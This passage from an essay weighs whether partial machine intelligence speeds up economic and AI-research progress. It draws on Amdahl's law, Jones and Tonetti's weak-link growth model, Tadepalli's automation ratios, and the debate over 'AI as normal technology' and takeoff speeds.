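Someone who holds the threshold view can deny premise 1 by arguing that abilities may be of little use until they are combined. Davidson explains why this might be true of ordinary jobs. The tasks in a job depend on each other in messy ways, and firms arrange the work for one person who knows the whole context. A system that can do a fifth of the tasks may save hardly any time if a person has to explain the context and check the results. Firms can reorganise their work to suit the machine, but this typically takes decades. If machines go from a fifth of the tasks to all of them within a few years, many firms will never reorganise around the partial systems, and the machines' usefulness will jump even though their abilities rose smoothly.

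A comparison with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of human tasks if evolution had shaped them for it. If AI is similar, tripling a model's size might be enough to take it from 20% of tasks to all of them. Davidson estimates that training the larger model would take about ten times as much computing, far less than his best guess of 10,000 times. If small differences in the underlying system can have such large effects, Bostrom's view that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days also becomes more plausible.

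However, the comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. Machine abilities are too uneven for that, so a system can be worth using for some tasks while it is hopeless at others. Evolution also didn't select chimpanzees for useful work, as Christiano has argued too, whereas companies train AI systems to do it. In AI research, the reorganisation has already happened. Chan and colleagues report that staff at leading companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all their coding. Partial ability is clearly useful there, even if a hospital or a law firm would find it harder to use.

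A defender of the threshold view can also accept premise 2 but argue that using machines to make better machines has little effect below a critical point. Tyler quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could suddenly become far more intelligent once it passed a "threshold of criticality". The term comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out unless each splitting atom sets off at least one more on average. If each improvement to an AI system leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much, one unit of improvement leads to *k* more, then *k*² more, and so on. When *k* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 units for a *k* of 0.5 and 10 for a *k* of 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

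In this view, today's systems help build their successors, but each round helps less than the last. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, says the key issue is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He wanted each side to write down the return curve it believed in, so people could check it against history.

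More recent writers often put the critical point at the stage when AI can do all of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that such systems would set off a runaway feedback loop. Growth past that point could be very steep. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

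There may well be a critical point, but systems can speed up progress before they reach it. When *k* is 0.9, each improvement that people make already leads to a total gain ten times as large. It would also be a coincidence if *k* reached 1 just as machines reached human level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even a machine that could design better machines might not cause Good's explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve. In their model, the loop can also become self-sustaining while people are still doing part of the research. The critical point could therefore come before or after human level.

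The threshold view is still plausible as a claim about where the largest speed-up begins. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of how much additional research effort speeds up progress in three areas of AI. If those estimates still held after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

### Whether the loop raises the rate

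Tyler's own example shows how much depends on premise 3. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so premises 1 and 2 have long been true of the chip industry. Yet for most of that time chip capacity doubled about every two years, a fast but steady pace. Thorstad cites research showing that between 1971 and 2014, the progress the industry got from a given amount of research fell by a factor of 18, and companies spent vastly more to keep up the pace. Better design tools presumably helped, but the problems grew harder at least as quickly.

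Other fields, such as drug development, have done worse. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they won fewer than one, even though their scientists had far better computers. Similarly, in the starting case of Hanson's model, ordinary computers already supply about 40% of technological progress, yet the economy grows at its usual 4.3% a year.

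An advocate of early acceleration must therefore show that machines help to make better machines, and that this help grows by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Chan and colleagues give a reason why it might. They accept that earlier technologies such as chips also had feedback loops, but argue that AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work than the last one did.

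Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score, and they multiply three quantities:

- **Progress from research.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has gone with about the same percentage increase in efficiency. This quantity is 1.
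- **Ability from progress.** Algorithms that are about 2.7 times as efficient raise a model's score by roughly 6.5 points. This quantity is 6.5.
- **Research from ability.** The last quantity is how much a one-point higher score raises the productivity of AI research.

The loop can keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing if the product is more than 1. For that to happen, a one-point increase in the score must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They stress that the calculation is rough, and they find signs that the figure has been rising.

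So the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need to sustain acceleration alone. Premise 3 requires less than that, only that progress be faster than it would be otherwise, and AI companies are also adding staff and computing power very quickly. In the chain-reaction formula, a *k* of 0.6 gives 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If the loop stayed at that strength, AI progress would eventually settle at about two and a half times the rate that the same growth in people and chips would produce without it. This would be a lasting acceleration without an explosion, though the multiplier is no more reliable than the rough 9% figure it is based on.

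Even a loop that passed the stricter test might produce only a temporary burst. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, which is a level gain inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help with some parts of model training much more than others.

People who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously are also unsure how strong the feedback loops will be. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds all assume that AI research is already automated, so they are weak evidence about what partial systems can do.

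Finally, faster progress in AI does not necessarily speed up civilisation. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI systems might keep getting better at improving AI, and perhaps at other work with easily checked results, while their usefulness elsewhere rose no faster than before. Premise 3 would then be true of AI research but not of the economy as a whole.

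## How the tasks left to people limit the gain

When machines speed up part of a job, the rest of it soon takes up most of the time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

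Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and machines can do the part that fills 90 of those days. If the machines work ten times as fast as people, they finish that part in nine days. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the machines finished their part instantly, the project would take ten days.

| Share of the work that machines take over | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast machines |
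|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making the machines faster soon stops helping, but giving them more of the work continues to speed up the job. Once the machines are very fast, the job doubles in speed each time the human part halves. The first doubling requires machines to take over half of the work, while a later one requires only an increase from 90% to 95%. The speed-up therefore starts with the first task that machines take over, as the early-acceleration claim requires, but most of it comes near the end, roughly as a defender of the threshold view would expect.

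Davidson's 2023 forecast already used this arithmetic. His figure of 1.25 for researchers freed from 20% of their tasks is 1 divided by 0.8.

Amdahl's law describes a job with a fixed list of steps. An economy is more flexible because when one thing becomes cheap, people use more of it and less of something else. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ.

### Weak links in an economy

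Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for combining tasks into total output:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y* is total output and *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i*. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so the term for a very abundant task shrinks towards zero. Every task is then a weak link, because total output would equal the amount of that task if all the others were infinitely abundant. When σ is 1 or more, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite.

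Economists also know the idea of weak links from Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory. Conversable Economist recounts that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold, and the quality of its other parts could not prevent the explosion.

The history of computers suggests that σ is below 1. If computing could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as chips improved. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, as computing got cheaper faster than people found uses for it.

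The main results use a σ of 0.3. This is one review's average for the elasticity between capital and labour, though two more recent studies put that elasticity between 0.4 and 0.7. Such estimates should be somewhat higher than σ itself, because they include the flexibility firms gain by automating more tasks.

Now suppose that the tasks making up a share *s* of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

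(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the result is Amdahl's limit with cost shares in place of time shares. The gain is smaller than Amdahl's law gives when σ is lower and larger when σ is higher.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

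The figure of a third comes from Jones and Tonetti, who assume that labour receives two thirds of GDP and that half of this goes to cognitive work. They give the gain at σ = 0.3 as 18%, but their formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist also reports a 19% gain, taken from Jones's published article, where cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2.

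A gain of 19% seems very small for an unlimited supply of free mental work. It is small partly because people would still have to do the physical work, and partly because of the choice of σ. If σ were 0.75, which is above most of the estimates, the economy would more than triple.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Many would be less productive, since a tax lawyer does not easily become an electrician, so the true gain probably lies between the formula's figure and 48%.

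A gain of this kind can easily be mistaken for acceleration. If the 19% arrived evenly over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, so an economy on a 2% trend would grow at about 3.8% a year for the decade and then return to 2%. Spread over 30 years, the same gain would add only about 0.6 points a year.

This result is also a problem for the threshold view. Machines that do all cognitive work infinitely well are far beyond human level, yet in this calculation they bring only a one-time gain. A lasting acceleration has to come from something the formula omits, such as faster research or machines that also do the physical work.

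### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to explain the growth of the past 70 years. In their account, either people or machines do each task, and firms switch to machines as soon as these become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve every year and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today is much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

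Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. In US private business it has averaged 1.2% a year since 1950. By one estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines and other capital earned about 35% of income over the period, so this lead contributed roughly 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.3 percentage points a year. That is slightly more than all of the growth, so the other sources together contributed about −0.1 points.

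They then estimate that if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over none of the tasks people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. Machines would have become very good at the old tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57%. For individual industries, they stop new automation in 1987, and the loss ranges from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles.

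This gives some support to the case for early acceleration, because it suggests that growth would have been far slower without machines that did only part of the work. But it also helps explain why growth stayed at about 2% through 150 years of inventions. The economy needed a constant supply of newly automated tasks just to maintain that rate. To raise it, AI would have to take over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

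The 87% figure rests on weak evidence, because nobody recorded which tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to reconstruct a record, but instead asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By averaging the answers, they estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In their instructions for the motor industry, they told the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, a phrase apparently left over from the agriculture version.

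The results depend heavily on those answers, and in a January 2026 draft Jones and Tonetti called the chatbot's estimate the key "weak link". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. The headline number has also changed between versions. In the January draft, they wrote that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87% figure comes from the March draft.

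Such an estimate can't settle whether growth will rise by a percentage point or two. The mechanism is more convincing because it requires only that machines improve faster than people and that σ is below 1. The history of computers supports both assumptions.

### Growth that rises for decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, so machines take over more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of the extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

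In the version based on US private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

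Neither version is a precise forecast. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about double the long-run rate, so it was too optimistic from the start. The results also change from draft to draft. In January the slow version put income in 2060 at 19% above trend rather than 13%. Slides that Jones presented in May show growth reaching 13% in the fast version, and the blog Bayesian Investor dates this to 2040.

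The drafts agree more closely on the shape of the growth path. Growth rises for decades while people still do essential tasks, so in this model partial machine intelligence does accelerate growth. In the slow version, growth is almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task. If a fixed share of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They suggest that people may keep some work for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. If such work made up 5% of tasks and machines became infinitely good at the other 95%, output would rise to about 3.6 times its earlier level at σ = 0.3.

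Jones and Tonetti write that the explosion comes only when "the last weak links are automated away". Their equations are slightly more permissive. Growth can also explode while people still do something, provided that their share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero and the feedback is strong enough. They measure the strength of the feedback with a number they call Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

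Here *h* is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the growth rate of total output. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1.

For private business, *h* is 0.5%, *x* is 1.7% and *g* is 3%, so Φ is about 1. A more exact calculation gives 0.95, and growth then rises over a very long time towards 19% a year. For the computer industry, *x* is about 4% and Φ is about 2. The explosion still takes about 40 years because the weak links disappear slowly.

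Because Φ is so close to 1, small changes in it greatly alter the long-run prediction. With a Φ of 0.90, growth would settle at 9% instead of 19%. Raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even in the version based on ordinary history. Since published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour reach 0.7, the model is poor evidence about whether an explosion is possible. It is better evidence that growth would speed up slowly, at least if machines keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace.

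The slow version also shows that the two sides may disagree very little. A lasting rise in the growth rate from 2% to 2.5% over half a century counts as acceleration, but most people who lived through it would call it ordinary gradual progress.

### When partly automated research speeds itself up

In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI speeds up research mainly by making society richer. AI companies can speed it up more directly by using their systems to improve the next ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for whether this would cause an explosion. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, AI researchers that run on those algorithms could improve them faster and faster. But the test assumes that AI can already do all of the research.

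*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, works out what happens when AI can do only some of the research. In the standard models, enough weak researchers can replace one excellent one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

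Neither is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks, the human tasks hold everything back, as in Amdahl's law. If it learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. For AI progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, two ratios must both be above 1:

- **Efficiency:** the growth rate of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of research effort.
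- **Capability:** the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

The second condition is harder to meet when σ is low, because a small human share then limits the total more. Neither condition requires full automation. In the model, the human share must keep shrinking but never reaches zero. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research could therefore begin well before machines reach human level, which contradicts any version of the threshold view that requires full automation first.

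Tadepalli then estimates both ratios from recent progress. The useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, which is barely enough.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that AI fails half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He includes only the progress he credits to better software, just under half of the total, because growth in computing is not part of this kind of feedback. This gives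 a capability ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

All these inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of the draws, and only capability in 7%. If he is right, AI research is more likely to run short of automated researchers than to be held up by tasks that only people can do.

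That conclusion assumes that length alone makes a task hard for AI. METR times tasks that have clear criteria for success, unlike choosing which problem deserves a year of work. OpenAI's agents also succeed far more often at some types of research task than at others, which length alone may not explain. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing that researchers need to run experiments and train new models. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback has about 60% of the strength it would need, which is within Tadepalli's 95% range of 0.44 to 2.21 for the lower of the two ratios.

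In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about the whole economy. Their slides quote the argument that once AI can do AI research, automated engineers will solve all the remaining bottlenecks. In the 2026 version, Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

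The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast human tasks disappear. In US private business, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone lets AI take over more than two thirds of the remaining human work in AI research each year. An economist who applies the first rate to AI will expect several decades of mild acceleration, while a forecaster who applies the second to the whole economy will expect explosive acceleration soon. Quite possibly, each rate is right for its own field, in which case AI research could speed up enormously while hospitals and building sites changed at their usual pace.

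### Whether the weak links will hold

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers the framework a very reasonable way to account for past growth but doubts that it will persuade people who expect AI to be different. Coey critiques Jones and Tonetti's January draft, but the March draft keeps the features that Coey questions.

In their model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the scarcest tasks, where the rewards are largest. But these rewards have long existed. Someone who could automate building work or nursing would have made a fortune at any time in the past century, and the historical rate of automation already reflects such incentives. In his May slides, Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous race for them in 2005. He also recalls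 that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job includes many tasks besides reading scans.

Coey's better reason for expecting a break with the past is that AI may change how research itself works. It could help scientists find and combine earlier results and choose more promising experiments. Jones and Tonetti take the parameters for these processes from earlier research and keep them fixed throughout the simulation. Coey admits that the evidence for a change is still anecdotal, and that it is much easier to suggest additions to a model than to build one that includes them.

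AI workers could also become much more numerous, as in Hanson's model. Coey suggests treating copies of AI systems as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate even without automating research.

Extra copies relieve a shortage of programmers if AI can program, but they don't directly help with a task that no AI system can do. A million digital engineers might design a robot that can do it. That would take research and testing, so the gain would still depend on how quickly machines take over new tasks. Until they do, each additional copy is worth less as copies become abundant, just as happened with computing power.

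The elasticity may also change. People sometimes get round a scarce task by reorganising the work rather than automating the task. When supermarkets let customers take goods off the shelves, for example, they no longer needed an assistant to fetch each item. If AI proves good at redesigning work like this, σ could rise, and a gain of 19% could become 50% or more. Nobody has shown that this is happening. For research, Tadepalli reports estimates that range from no substitution between computing and researchers to easy substitution.

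Bayesian Investor argues that σ will soon stop mattering, because human tasks will no longer be the weak links. He expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. Energy and similar inputs would then limit growth. He thinks Jones's model would give the same growth if it used his assumptions, so the two mostly disagree about when such robots will arrive. His reasoning supports a threshold more than it supports early acceleration, since growth is fastest once production no longer needs human labour. That threshold would come later than human level as defined here, because it includes physical work. Conversable Economist adds that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

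Another of Coey's points favours early acceleration more directly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, and improving the machine never makes a person better at a task. In practice people often work with AI on the same task, as when a doctor uses it to reach a diagnosis. If AI makes people faster at the tasks that hold the economy back, partial systems could add more to growth than they do in the model.

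### Human checking as the last weak link

Even if machines could do every other task, people might still have to check their work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this need for checking will limit growth once AI systems act with little supervision. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of having a machine do a task falls much more than the cost of checking the result, which depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds.

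By Amdahl's law, if checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it used to take, AI can make the whole process at most five times as fast. Checking is also harder to keep up with than a task like teaching kindergarten, because the amount of checking grows with the amount machines produce. Twice as much software needs twice as much review, unless people are willing to review a smaller share of it.

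AI could do the checking too, and in some fields this works well. A computer can verify a mathematical proof completely, once people agree that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove. Catalini and colleagues warn that in other fields AI checking may give false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots and the checker may miss the first system's mistakes. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing its simpler parts, which AI takes over from junior staff.

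Companies can remove the bottleneck by not checking the work. Catalini and colleagues think many companies will find this profitable, since they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise quickly while undetected errors piled up, so growth would look faster than it was.

This claim rests on a theoretical model, not on measurements of how much checking slows growth today. People also stop checking machines that have proved reliable, and hardly anyone verifies a calculator's arithmetic. People come to trust a machine quickly when its mistakes show at once. But a mistake in a new drug or a bridge design may take ten years to appear, and a faster machine does not shorten the wait.

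## The reply that this is only gradual progress

The objection that AI is "only gradual progress" may mean three different things, and each needs its own answer. It may mean that growth will stay on its old trend, or that AI will transform the world without a sudden jump. It could also mean that Tyler has stretched "machine intelligence" to cover every tool since writing, so that his claim can never be wrong.

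### Growth on its old trend

The 2% trend that Jones relies on is an average. Income per person fell in the Great Depression and recovered in the Second World War, as Conversable Economist points out. Even so, Americans have become almost twenty times richer since 1870. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that AI may be the "latest great idea letting us maintain 2% growth for a while longer", a view he calls pessimistic but possible.

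Even inventions as large as electricity leave no mark on the chart. Jones (2025) explains this with what he calls the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in the same place. In this theory, the growth rate equals the amount of research multiplied by the growth each unit of research yields. That yield keeps falling because ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth at 2%.

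A simple calculation shows what a new tool would have to do to raise the rate of progress. Suppose that each 1% advance in technology cuts the yield of research by 2%. When technology advances by 2% a year, the yield falls by 4% a year, and research effort, including the help that researchers get from their tools, has to grow by 4% a year to make up for it.

| Research effort | Growth at the start | Growth after 10 years | Growth in the long run |
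|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 4% a year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Stops growing | 2.0% | 1.4% | Falls towards zero |
| Doubles at once, then grows by 4% a year | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Grows by 6% a year from now on | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

If a tool doubles what every researcher can do and then stops improving, technology ends up about 41% ahead of where it would have been, but growth returns to 2%. Growth stays higher only if the tool makes research effort grow faster year after year. Early growth figures could be very misleading, because for nearly twenty years the one-off doubling produces faster growth than the lasting improvement does.

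The steady trend is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will raise growth merely because it is useful, but a weaker reason to expect growth to stay at 2%. The trend covers a handful of technologies in one country, and none of them took over as wide a range of mental work as AI could. Jones himself writes that the case "can certainly be made that this time is different", because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects.

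The trend is also less steady by other measures. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts growth in US output per hour of work at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then. It suggests that growth slowed because older general-purpose technologies have run out of new benefits. If AI brought the rate back to 2.3% and kept it there, that would be an acceleration compared with the past two decades but a return to normal compared with the 1960s.

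### What compilers did for growth

A compiler is a program that translates code people can read into the instructions that a processor runs. If every compiler disappeared tonight, programmers would have to write those instructions by hand, and the development of new software would become far slower. Yet US economic growth did not visibly rise after IBM released one of the first widely used compilers, for the language Fortran, in 1957.

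This is partly because programming was then a tiny part of the economy. Suppose it made up 0.1% of output and compilers made programmers five times as productive. The saving would be four fifths of 0.1%, or 0.08% of output. Spread over ten years, it would add less than 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. National growth often changes by whole percentage points from one year to the next, so nobody could see such a small effect on a chart.

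Compilers mattered much more later, when people used them to write software that nobody would have attempted by hand. Even a large effect like this may not appear as faster growth. If growth would have been 1.9% a year without compilers and was 2% with them, seventy years of compilers have made people about 7% richer than they would otherwise be. Measured growth would still be 2% both before and after compilers, provided that other sources of growth faded as compilers spread.

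The thought experiment also exaggerates what compilers added. People who lost them today would have a vast amount of software they could no longer maintain, and few programmers who knew how to work without them. In a world that had never had compilers, people would have trained for the harder job and found other shortcuts. Removing a tool shows how much people depend on it now, which can be far more than it contributed when it arrived. Jones and Tonetti apply a similar thought experiment to the whole economy by estimating how much growth would have been lost if automation had stopped in 1950.

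Both sides can misuse such examples. Advocates of early acceleration show only that AI assistants are useful when they point out how badly programmers would miss them. The steady growth that gradualists cite is compatible with the tools having had some effect.

AI may still differ from compilers, which automated the translation of code and got better at it but left the design of programs to people. Each generation of AI systems has taken over more of the programmer's job. In the calculation above, a compiler resembles the one-off doubling of research effort, while AI could resemble the faster yearly growth if it keeps taking over new tasks for long enough.

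### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue on different grounds that change will be gradual. They expect AI's effects to take a long time to arrive, though "normal" does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them, such as AI code editors. People then have to adopt the products and eventually change how they live and work. Adoption can take decades even when methods improve very quickly.

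Electricity spread slowly. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began to adopt electric power in the 1890s, but that it overtook steam only around 1920 and the transition lasted until the 1940s. An unchanged growth rate a few years after an invention is therefore weak evidence about its eventual effect. But the delay doesn't fully explain why growth didn't rise, because growth stayed at about 2% even after factories had finished the change.

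Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow AI down. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes their evidence at length before disputing it. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. A game-playing program improved through a feedback loop in a few hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades to improve through the same kind of loop, because a crash on a real road does far more harm than a lost game.

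They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Most of these users used it rarely, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a saving of about a quarter on the hours in which people used it.

The AI Futures Project, a Californian research group known for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at almost everything within a few years, replies that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years buying a prediction tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group argues that driverless cars learned slowly because AI at the time needed so much data. It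 adds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so faster learning is possible.

These figures are good evidence that adoption doesn't have to take decades, at least when people can start using a product without anyone's permission. They don't show that progress has sped up. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan may save lives, but doctors who adopted earlier tools also saved lives.

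AI Futures Project bases its case for a break with the trend on a forecast, made in 2025, that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. It expects this to happen first inside AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own systems. Superintelligent systems could then overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Much of the speed-up in the wider economy would therefore come after AI reaches human level, as the threshold view predicts.

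Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, so faster progress in methods does not directly bring faster change. They also doubt that more research means more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers in crowded fields tend to stick to established ideas, and AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades.

The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect "a gradual increase in the role of automation in AI development", and the AI Futures Project says that its model has no discontinuities either. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any threshold of ability will bring sudden impacts. They also point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, which is Tyler's main premise, but they see no sign of explosive progress. The camps disagree about how steeply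 progress will rise, and calling the rise "gradual" does not settle that.

Other critics attack the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This may well be true, but an unpredictable technology could disappoint people as easily as speed up progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains its readership, it isn't evidence of how fast the economy will grow.

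### A smooth path to a transformed world

"Gradual" can also mean that AI will transform everything, but without a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano inherited the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008.

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse one will change the world almost as much. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, so large changes begin well before the strongest systems exist. Christiano contrasts this with a picture in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

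This is why he says a slow takeoff means more impact, sooner. If two people both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one who expects a slow takeoff should predict an extraordinary economy in the late 2030s, while the one who expects a fast takeoff can predict an ordinary one. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* adds that on the slow path, many of the problems of controlling AI will already have appeared in weaker systems, while on the fast path the danger never becomes much more obvious in advance.

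Gradual progress in this sense is early acceleration. Anyone who rejects the early-acceleration claim has to deny that slightly worse systems have almost as much effect as slightly better ones.

### Yudkowsky's answer

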